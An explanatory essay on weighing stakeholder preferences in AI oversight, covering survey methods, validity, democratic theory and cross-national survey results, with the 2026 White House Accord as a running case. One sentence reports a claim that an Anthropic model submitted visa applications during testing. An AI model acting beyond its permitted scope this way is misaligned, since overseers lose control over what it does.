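# How much weight stakeholder preferences should carry in designing AI oversight

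## What are stakeholder preferences about AI oversight, and how are they collected?

AI oversight consists of the rules and bodies, such as required tests, licences, regulators and auditors, that check AI developers and their systems. A stakeholder is anyone affected by an oversight decision or responsible for carrying it out, including the general public, workers, AI companies, officials and researchers. Stakeholder preferences are their views on how oversight should work, such as who should do it and how strict it should be.

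People show some preferences through what they do, such as voting for a candidate who promises a law, joining a campaign or cancelling a subscription. But much of the evidence on AI oversight consists of elicited preferences, which people state because a researcher asked. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI, all from 2014 to 2023. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that US government strategy papers on AI frequently cite survey results, and that surveys have influenced AI policy in Britain and corporate strategy at Anthropic and OpenAI.

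Anyone who uses evidence about stakeholder preferences has to judge whether people's answers capture what they want, and how much those wants should determine the design of AI oversight. These two questions are easy to confuse.

### What an oversight scheme has to settle

Whoever designs a scheme has at least six choices to make:

- Its goal. A scheme might aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with AI, or to protect people from unfair decisions, loss of privacy or loss of work. A body built for one of these goals may be useless for another.
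- Who runs it. The candidates include a government agency, an independent regulator, a private auditor and the company itself, alone or together.
- Whether it binds. Companies can promise to do something, or a legislature can require it and fine those who don't.
- How far it reaches. One country can act alone, or several can agree on common rules.
- What the inspectors look at. They might test the finished model, follow its training, or look only at whether the company's own safety procedures work.
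- What happens after a failure. The mildest answer is a report to the company's board. Harsher ones are public disclosure, compensation, and an order to take the model out of use.

These choices interact. A person can easily favour both voluntary rules and compulsory shutdowns, but a purely voluntary scheme gives nobody the power to order a model out of use. A pollster who asks about each feature separately will not see this conflict.

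### The White House Accord

All six choices were still open in the United States in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them too. The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems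 found.

The Accord had no dates at first. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 4 in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the dates that the White House and the companies later agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

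The Accord is one set of answers to the six choices, and most of those answers are contestable. Mascellino lists the dangers as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. The list omits job losses, which Dreksler and colleagues found to be among the risks the public perceives most prominently. The companies run the scheme and hire the people who check them.

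Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. However, the signatories agreed to a text that says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Mascellino. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

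The scope of the audits is not entirely clear. Mascellino paraphrases the outside auditor's role as assessing whether a company's controls are working. In the December statement, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much broader task. A model might still be dangerous even if the company's controls work as designed, because the design missed something.

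The handling of failures was also still taking shape. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the government's AI task force told the companies in October to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's first action followed that episode.

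### Six ways of asking

A government could use several methods to find out whether people would rather let AI companies pick their own auditors, as under the Accord, or have a public agency pick them. These methods would not all produce the same kind of answer.

In an opinion poll, researchers ask a sample of several hundred or several thousand people fixed questions and report the percentages. Respondents usually get very little information first, perhaps a sentence on what an auditor does, but some pollsters give more. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2023 poll in which US voters saw arguments for international and for national regulation of AI before choosing between them. 41% preferred international regulation, 24% preferred national regulation, and about a third chose neither.

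Sample size is seldom a poll's main weakness. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found a median of 607 participants. If a random sample of that size splits evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/607), or about 4 percentage points either way. But the formula covers only error from random sampling. Only 14 of the 44 papers claimed a representative sample, and Tahaei and colleagues found the term used so loosely that it gave "an illusion of representation".

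A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. For example, a respondent might choose between a national scheme with binding rules and a company-picked auditor, and a treaty with voluntary rules and an agency-picked auditor. Respondents read a short explanation of each feature and repeat the choice with new pairs, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. If, hypothetically, respondents chose schemes with an agency-picked auditor 58% of the time and schemes with a company-picked auditor 42% of the time, the 16-point gap would be the average effect of who picks the auditor, given the other features on offer. This works because the other features vary at random and so balance out on average.

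Interviews involve far fewer people, often a few dozen auditors, safety engineers, officials or workers, whom the researcher usually chooses for what they know or stand to lose. The interviewer explains the topic as needed, asks open questions and follows up on the replies. The researcher then identifies reasons and objections in the transcripts. Interviews can show why an auditor would refuse to work for a client that can dismiss auditors at will, but not how many auditors would.

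In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and invites anyone to reply in writing. The proposal serves as the briefing, and it can be long and technical. The result is a set of submissions, usually with an official summary. Each reply is partly an answer to the government's questions and partly lobbying. Respondents select themselves, and companies and campaign groups have staff to write replies, so a count of replies for and against is weak evidence of public opinion.

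A deliberative poll starts like an ordinary one, with a questionnaire for a random sample. The participants then receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups and put questions to experts. They don't have to reach agreement. Afterwards they fill in the same questionnaire again, and the organisers report the percentages before and after.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the issue, then write recommendations together and vote on them. An assembly on AI auditors might reject both options and propose, say, that companies pay into a common fund from which an agency hires the auditors. A poll would record that answer only if the pollster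 had thought to include it.

Methods of collecting preferences differ widely in how much control they give respondents over what they say. In a poll, the researcher writes every question and every permitted answer. In the review by Tahaei and colleagues, 38 of the 44 papers lacked any feedback from participants at the design stage. Tahaei and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which sorts citizens' involvement in planning into eight rungs. Attitude surveys are on the fourth rung, "consultation", which they consider legitimate but insufficient alone. The ladder ranks methods by the power they give people, not by accuracy, so a method could rank high and still give a poor picture of what most people want.

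### Validity

This kind of accuracy is called validity, the degree to which an answer reflects what the researcher means to measure. Researchers can't observe trust in auditors directly, so they infer it from answers about, for instance, auditors' competence and honesty. That inference can be wrong even when the sample is perfect.

Surveys can go wrong through their samples or their questions, even on subjects far simpler than AI oversight. Tahaei and colleagues recall British health surveys in which one result put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, with no such discrepancy for the majority population. Preferences about AI oversight are harder to survey because people know whether they smoke, but may have no view on who should appoint AI auditors until someone asks them.

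Respondents who are unfamiliar with AI oversight may answer a survey question even if they had no opinion before it was asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Framing effects are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or the considerations it mentions. Dreksler and colleagues warn that simple differences in terminology can yield vastly different responses. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that seem acceptable to others. For example, an engineer at an AI company might tell an interviewer that outside audits are welcome because opposing them would sound bad. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. It arises here because respondents can demand stricter checks without paying for them or waiting longer for a product.

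No method avoids all four problems, and fixing one can introduce another. Deliberative polls reduce unfamiliarity by teaching people about the subject, but the briefing materials also frame the issue. Interviews leave room for people to say "I've never thought about it", but the interviewer's presence may affect their answers. Conjoint experiments make respondents trade one good thing against another, which is closer to a real decision than answering separate questions, but the oversight schemes they compare are still imaginary.

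### Evidential and normative weight

The validity of preference data affects its evidential weight, which is how far the data should change one's estimate of what people want. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that most citizens want a public agency to pick AI auditors, and a poll then finds a majority in favour. If the question was so leading that it would produce a majority nine times in ten when most citizens want this, and six times in ten when they do not, the official should raise the estimate to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). With a neutral question that produced a false majority only one time in ten, the same result would justify raising it to 90%.

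Normative weight is how much a preference, once known, should count in the decision, and better polling cannot determine it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for safety frameworks informed by "technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". Many people could endorse that phrase while disagreeing about which should prevail when expertise and stakeholder input conflict.

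Evidential and normative weight can come apart in either direction. Imagine that every executive at the six Accord companies would prefer to choose the company's auditor, and says so truthfully in a confidential interview. As a measurement this is about as good as it gets. But the auditor is there to check those very executives, so their preference should not decide who makes the appointment. (Their reasons may still be worth hearing. They may know, for instance, that very few firms have staff who could do the work.)

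Suppose a welfare agency plans to let an AI system rule on benefit claims. It uses an English-only web form to ask claimants whether they want a human to hear appeals, and forty out of several thousand reply. The replies are nearly worthless as a measure of what claimants want, because the people who did not answer may be exactly those who cannot use the form. Claimants still have a strong claim to shape the appeals process, because the system's mistakes will harm them. The agency should ask them again, properly, before it switches the system on, rather than treat the forty replies as the claimants' verdict or conclude that claimants have no view that matters.

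## Why should stakeholders' preferences count at all?

There are three common reasons for consulting the people AI oversight affects: they may have a right to a say, they may be more likely to obey and defend rules they accept, and they may know things the designers don't. One can accept any of these reasons and reject the others, and each requires different data.

### The right to a say

The argument from rights runs like this:

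1. People should be able to influence decisions that significantly affect them.
2. Decisions about AI oversight significantly affect people, because they settle what risks AI companies may impose on them.
3. Therefore, those people should be able to influence decisions about AI oversight.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin defended a sweeping version, which Fung and Gray summarise as giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion, but still found it troubling. He asked whether people who pay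 more tax should get more of a say, and recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

Valentini (2024) objects in *Who Should Decide?* that being affected by a decision often gives people no claim to make it. In an example borrowed from Robert Nozick, rejected suitors may be deeply hurt, but they get no say in whom someone marries, though they can ask that person to take their feelings into account. Defenders of the principle that affected people should have a say reply that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights, and everyone has a right to choose a spouse. Valentini answers that this still leaves several acceptable procedures for many decisions, so something other than the principle must determine which one to use.

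The defenders' reply works better for AI than Valentini's examples suggest. A person who turns down a suitor exercises a right, whereas no company has a comparable right to expose strangers to cyberattacks or wrong benefit decisions. But Valentini's last point still applies, because a legislature can't use the principle to decide whether affected people should elect the regulator, sit on its board or have a right of appeal.

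The argument from rights also gives only weak support to polls. Poll respondents can't put an issue on the agenda or dismiss an official who ignores their answers, and most people never get asked. Fung and Gray count voting, speaking at a council meeting, protesting and having a union as ways of exercising influence. They also count a weaker one, a legal duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect people. A poll can inform that review, but it can't replace a representative whom voters can remove. The argument from rights first needs data on who bears which risks and whether those people already have a way to object. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire" that flags a decision when it harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. A government could apply this test without asking anyone what they prefer.

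Consent is a stricter standard. If nobody may impose a serious risk without the consent of everyone exposed, one person's refusal is enough to block a technology that carries such a risk, and hardly any technology would pass. A poll can't establish consent either. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Those 78% can't consent for the other 22%, and they didn't agree to any particular scheme themselves.

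### Acceptance and compliance

The practical argument makes no appeal to rights:

1. Oversight works only if the people it binds obey it, and lasts only if nobody overturns it.
2. People are likelier to obey and keep oversight that matches their preferences.
3. Therefore, designers who want oversight to work should match it to people's preferences.

Sargent and colleagues make a similar argument, warning that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance or hostility without public support, but their survey did not test this. The second premise is the most open to doubt, because people may care more about how officials reached a decision than about whether it matches their wishes.

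The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people obey authorities they consider legitimate, and that fair procedures make authorities seem legitimate. He defines legitimacy as the property of an authority that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just" (quoted in a guide for police from the US Justice Department's COPS Office). Walters and Bolger (2019), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies and found that people who thought procedures fair tended to think the authorities legitimate, and that those who did tended to comply. The direct link from fair procedure to compliance was fairly weak, and it was not reliable in studies that followed people over time.

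However, most research on procedural fairness concerns authorities dealing with individuals, as when an official rejects a building permit. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments in Sweden on decisions that bind a whole group. In some, people imagined that a referendum, local politicians or expert officials had decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In others, real school classes received about $290 each and had to choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and keeping it for a party. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as getting the more open or participatory procedure. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives decided.

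This seems to support the second premise, but *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) complicates it by separating the effect of getting one's own way from that of seeing the majority get its way. In the study, 975 Swedes learned about a proposal to liberalise immigration law, said what they wanted and what they thought most citizens wanted, and then read what politicians had decided. Participants who got the decision they wanted were more willing to comply, by 3.1 points on a ten-point scale. Whether the decision followed the majority's preference made no further difference. But when politicians had closely followed a public debate before deciding, willingness to comply was 1.2 points higher than when there had been no real debate.

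For a rough comparison, suppose 60% of the public want an agency to pick AI auditors and 40% want companies to pick them. Choosing the agency would raise average willingness to comply by (0.6 − 0.4) × 3.1, or about 0.6 points, half the effect of listening. The two effects would be equal at a split of about 70 to 30. It's a big assumption that answers about Swedish immigration law carry over to AI, but if they do, officials facing a narrow majority would raise willingness to comply more by listening visibly than by doing what the majority wants.

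Even when decision-makers listen, the people who lose may not believe it. The same three researchers followed 214 parents who had protested against a plan to reorganise a suburb's schools. The council compromised and spared about half of them. Parents who liked the compromise became more satisfied with local democracy, but those who disliked it did not, and they were hard to convince that the politicians had paid attention.

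*Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) is more optimistic about participation. It argues the right comparison is with ordinary representative politics. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants rated a participatory process fairer than a representative one even when they disliked the outcome. But rating a process as fair is different from accepting its outcome, so this finding is compatible with the Swedish ones. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment with 181 online workers. All of them saw decisions that went against their stated views, on topics such as the minimum wage. Those who had explored a display of other participants' voices and experiences judged the decisions more legitimate.

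All of these are answers to questions, and people can call a decision legitimate and then ignore it. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports some evidence on behaviour from a laboratory game, in which a policy raised cooperation more when the players had chosen it democratically than when the experimenters had imposed it. The design ruled out the explanation that groups which choose such policies are simply more cooperative. But the players had a real vote, so it doesn't follow that people would cooperate more with a rule because it matched a poll.

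Evidence from real governments is harder to interpret. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) credits new digital tools and a change in values and communication with raising citizens' trust in Taiwan from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But there is no comparison case, and Taiwan also changed its ruling party in 2016 and contained Covid unusually well in 2020.

The practical argument also depends on who has to comply. The rules in the White House Accord apply to six companies and the auditors they hire, not to ordinary citizens. Taken alone, the argument therefore gives the most weight to whoever can best resist the rules, even when that is a company that needs checking. The public matters more for whether oversight lasts, because voters can replace the legislators who wrote it. The useful data here show how strongly people feel and what they would do, since a scheme that 70% of people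 mildly like may still fail if the other 30% would sue, strike or vote over it.

### What affected people know

According to the argument from knowledge, designers should ask the people who live with AI systems about the harms those systems cause. Designers can't write good rules without knowing what these harms are and how much each one matters, and the people who live with the systems already know some of this that designers don't.

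Percentages are often unnecessary for learning from stakeholders. If one benefit claimant reports that the appeals line closes before her shift ends, the agency has learned of a possible problem and can check it without knowing how many others would say the same. The right data for this purpose are interviews, complaints, incident reports and open-ended survey answers.

Majority rule can even destroy the information that stakeholders' preferences provide. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss AI developers who train systems on people's judgements of what is harmful. If most of those people don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's judgements will miss them too. One remedy is to choose judges from the groups that the harm would affect most. A regulator compiling a list of harms to test for has the same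 problem.

Stakeholders' local knowledge is fairly limited. A claimant knows that the system refused her, but not whether it treats her postcode as a sign of fraud, which an auditor can discover only by comparing thousands of cases. Nobody has lived through a biological attack planned with AI, so there is no local knowledge of that danger to collect. People who know a harm also may not know how to fix it, which is why many people would let the public choose the goals of oversight and let experts choose the methods.

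Stakeholders are only partly experts on priorities. They are the best judges of how much a loss of privacy bothers them, but they have no special insight into whether protecting everyone's privacy should come before preventing a catastrophe. Rose writes that institutionalising public input "yields superior policy outcomes", but the example from Taiwan concerns trust, and people can trust a bad policy.

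### Trustees and ignorant voters

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their member of parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On this trustee view, a legislator who thinks the public is wrong about AI audits should vote against public opinion. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, quoted by Esaiasson and colleagues, added the condition that representatives who depart from people's views must be able to give good reasons in terms of people's own interests. Preference data are still useful under this rule because they show which decisions need explaining.

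Burke's argument also depends on voters being able to remove the trustee. They can remove a senator, but not the executives who run the White House Accord's scheme or the auditors those executives hire, so the trustee view doesn't justify either group in overruling the public.

The philosopher Jason Brennan raises a different objection in *Against Democracy* (2016). A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and many know very little about policy. Brennan argues that people have a right to have competent bodies make high-stakes decisions about them, and that rule by an ignorant majority violates this right. His argument seems to apply well to AI oversight, which is both technical and new. *Democracy and Representation* similarly argues that people lack the information, analytical skill and imagination to form definite preferences over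 all the options that affect them.

One reply is that many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a rule that gives power to the knowledgeable would give much of it to the people being inspected. Another is that Brennan would still collect preference data. Under one of Brennan's proposals, citizens state their preferences and take a short test of basic political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate what the public would want if it were well informed. This is a case against relying on raw percentages.

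### Preferences, values and reasons

Preferences can mislead even when people are well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's observation that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A warehouse worker who has spent years under monitoring software might ask only for gentler targets because removing the software seems impossible.

Campaigns can deliberately shape preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that designers who aim only to satisfy the preferences people express can't distinguish an AI system that respects its users from one that changes what those users want. Designing oversight only to satisfy expressed preferences has the same problem. AI companies can advertise against strict audits, and they run the chatbots that voters may ask about them. A later poll might accurately show that the public is content with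 voluntary audits, but that would be a poor reason to keep them.

Counting only the preferences people would have if nothing had distorted them requires someone to decide which preferences are distorted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Without one, a company could dismiss demand for strict audits as panic, and a union could dismiss satisfaction with weak audits as resignation. A more modest remedy is to show people real alternatives before asking what they prefer, and to check whether groups that saw different campaigns give different answers.

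Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that preferences are not basic, because people construct them out of values and reasons. Two respondents might both want an agency to pick AI auditors, one because she values independence and the other because he expects the agency to be cheap. A poll would record the same answer from both, but if the agency turned out to be expensive, only he would change his mind.

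A question can also elicit the wrong kind of preference. In one example, most users of a language model say they would enjoy having it write copyrighted short stories. Their answers may be a fair guide to what they would enjoy, but they don't show what the users would think is right after considering the copyright holders.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper is about what developers should train AI systems to do rather than about regulators, but it fairly clearly implies a bigger role for stakeholders in oversight, as people who offer reasons and make agreements. However, few people can take part in negotiations. A survey can reach many of those who can't, and their answers are still evidence of their values, especially if the researcher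 asks for their reasons.

### Who counts?

Millions of people outside the United States use the models that the White House Accord covers but had no vote for the government that negotiated it. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that living in the same territory only ever mattered as a proxy for how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's dealings with each other are. On this view, the right to vote should cross borders where those dealings do, though Goodin allows that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of laws that affect them. No government is likely to try this soon. Valentini's weaker duty, to take affected people's interests into account, would be much easier to adopt, and a regulator could use surveys and interviews from abroad to help meet it.

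Future people can't answer surveys. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. Even if that's right, it doesn't protect them. If a catastrophe could leave later generations a ruined world, someone alive has to speak for them, relying on an argument about their interests because there is no data about their wishes.

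Oversight affects AI companies, but some versions of the principle cover only important or fundamental interests, and lost profit rarely qualifies. In Valentini's example of academic hiring, the candidates are arguably the people the decision affects most, but a committee that set out to serve their interests, beyond treating them fairly, would defeat the purpose of hiring. An auditor who served the audited company's interests would likewise defeat the purpose of auditing, though the company's reasons may still be worth hearing.

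Once the list of people is settled, we still have to decide how much weight each person's preferences get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain a relevant theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the planner satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the planner prefers one option to another whenever everybody else does. Then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. The theorem does not determine the weights, but Harsanyi gave a separate argument for making them equal.

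Counting everyone's welfare equally can lead to a different decision than giving everyone an equal vote. Suppose an AI benefits system would reduce the welfare of each of 100 claimants by 50 units and raise that of each of 1,000 taxpayers by 1 unit. The total loss of 5,000 units exceeds the total gain of 1,000, but the system would win a vote by 1,000 to 100. Most polls work like the vote, because they record which side people are on but little about how much they stand to lose. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss narrowing this gap by giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them.

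### How much weight each reason gives

The three reasons lead to different weights even on a single question, such as who should appoint AI auditors. If preferences count because people have a right to a say, then the people a failed audit would endanger deserve weight in proportion to the danger they face, even if a survey measures their preferences badly.

On the practical argument, a preference matters only as a forecast of what people will do. If companies would refuse to take part in a scheme in which an agency picks the auditors, their objection matters a great deal under a voluntary accord and much less under a law with fines. If the public would accept either arrangement as long as officials listened to its views, its preference between the two deserves little weight on this argument, however large the majority.

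If the aim of consulting stakeholders is to learn something, the weight of each person's view depends on what that person is in a position to know. An auditor who lost a client after writing a critical report may deserve more attention than a thousand respondents who have never met an auditor, but only about what happened on that job.

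## What do surveys say people want from AI oversight?

In surveys with very different designs, most people want someone to regulate AI and think safety should come before innovation. Their answers about who should regulate it depend heavily on which options the researcher offers.

### A seven-country experiment

The broadest evidence comes from a conjoint experiment in December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,000 in each. They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

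Each respondent then compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. A short text before each set gave some benefits and risks, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. Every proposal had three features, and a computer picked one of two versions of each at random:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation.
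- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would work at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both.

The main result for each version of a feature is its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that version that people chose. In symbols this is E[Y | X = l], where Y is 1 for a chosen proposal and 0 for a rejected one, and X = l means that feature X takes version l. People choose one proposal from each pair, so each version of a feature that nobody cares about has a marginal mean of 50%.

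Safety had a marginal mean of about 56%, 12 points higher than innovation at about 44%. Government scored about 3 points higher than firms, and international rules scored about 3 points higher than national ones.

People preferred safety proposals more strongly than a 12-point gap suggests. In three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so people couldn't show a preference for safety, and these pairs pulled the average towards 50%. When the purposes differed, people must have picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they picked government over firms, and international over national rules, only 52% or 53% of the time.

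By comparison, they picked whichever proposal came first on the screen 56% of the time, so the order of the proposals swayed them more than the choice between government and firms did. This doesn't bias the results, because the features were equally common in both positions.

The preference for government also grew during the survey. It was about 4 points stronger in the second area a respondent saw than in the first, which implies that there was hardly any preference at the start. The safety gap showed no clear change. (About 39% of respondents failed a fairly tricky attention check, but the results are much the same without them.)

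### Differences between countries

The safety gap was 12 to 14 points in all three areas. Government had no clear lead over firms in the workplace, but led by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. International rules had their biggest lead in warfare, at 5 points.

Countries differed much more. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the other option, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the 5% level.

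| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

No country clearly preferred innovation, but the evidence for a safety preference is weak in India and China. Much of the overall lead for government over firms comes from China, and the average lead in the other six countries is only 1.6 points. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and South Africans leaned the same way. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may turn to private regulators where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology.

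The overall lead for international rules is also a poor guide to whether a treaty could succeed. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, so a treaty without them would leave out much of the AI it was meant to govern.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches don't match what citizens want, and that the American combination of innovation, self-regulation and national rules fits public preferences least. Their case is strong on the purpose of regulation but weak on the rest. They estimate that US respondents would choose a national safety scheme developed by firms over a randomly chosen alternative about 57% of the time, and that putting government in charge would raise this to 60%. The White House Accord, which relies on companies but lists serious dangers as its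 target, is closer to the 57% scheme than to the one Americans liked least.

The experiment also covers only three of the six choices involved in designing an oversight scheme. It leaves out whether the rules are binding, what inspectors examine and what happens after a failure.

### Elite and other respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the gap in favour of government was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not differ clearly on national or international rules.

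Most people who design AI oversight would fall into the elite group. If they judge public opinion by the people they know, they may underestimate how much others want safety and overestimate how much others want government to provide it.

However, the comparison was exploratory and pooled all seven countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. Since India and China also had the smallest safety gaps, some of the difference may come from nationality rather than social position. A high income also doesn't make someone an expert on AI, so the comparison can't show whether experts disagree with the public.

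People who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, also favoured safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference.

### Why an average can mislead

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a feature can have a positive gap even when most respondents prefer the alternative and everyone chooses rationally. They study the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in a proposal's chance of winning when one feature changes. For a feature with two versions, this is essentially the gap between their marginal means. It combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

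Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora each compare all 28 pairs of the eight proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's design. Ann cares most about who develops the rules, and always picks government over firms. Ben and Cora slightly prefer firms, but they choose first by purpose, then by level, and consider who develops the rules only to break a tie.

In 16 of the 28 pairs, one proposal relies on government and the other on firms. Ann picks government in all 16. Ben and Cora pick firms in the 4 pairs where the proposals are otherwise identical. In the other 12, their choice depends on purpose or level, which favors the government proposal in 6 pairs and the firms proposal in 6.

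| Respondent | Prefers | Picks government | Picks firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Government | 16 | 0 |
| Ben | Firms | 6 | 10 |
| Cora | Firms | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | 28 | 20 |

Government wins 28 of 48 contests (58%), although two of the three people prefer firms. Its marginal mean is 55%, compared with 45% for firms. This 10-point gap is about three times the gap in the real experiment.

The example also gives a rough test of the real results. If a fraction q of people choose like Ann and the rest choose like Ben, government beats firms in q + (1 − q) × 6/16 of their contests. Government actually won between 52% and 53%, which would require only about a quarter of people to choose like Ann. Safety won 61% of its contests with innovation, which would still require under 40%. These are extreme cases, and nothing suggests that the public divides this way. But the pooled gaps alone don't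 prove that most people prefer government to firms or safety to innovation.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average on the grounds that it equals a feature's effect on a candidate's or party's expected vote share, however strong or varied voters' preferences are. This is reassuring for a party deciding what to promise on AI. But a regulator who wants to know whether most people would rather have government or firms write the rules still has to ask them directly. Anyone who treats the average as the public's view gives Ann more influence than Ben without arguing that she should have it.

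### Surveys that put both sides

Other surveys do ask directly, and their results make it much more likely that a majority wants safety first. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 3,610 registered US voters. Respondents read a briefing on each topic, and for most proposals they rated arguments for and against before saying whether they were in favour. Kull, Lewitus and Thomas report in *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI* that experts on each side of the debate reviewed the material.

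One proposal would require tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or medical cover. Although the opposing arguments included warnings that testing would hurt innovation and raise prices, 81% of respondents were in favour. For another proposal, 77% supported government audits of such programs and a requirement that companies fix the problems found.

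Respondents were nearly as keen on new institutions:

- 74% favoured a federal agency to monitor AI, define best practice and enforce rules, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. They favoured it even though 61% found it convincing that companies could more easily capture a single agency.
- 77% favoured a treaty on large-scale AI, with an international agency to inspect countries' projects. Here 58% found it convincing that such an agency would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power.

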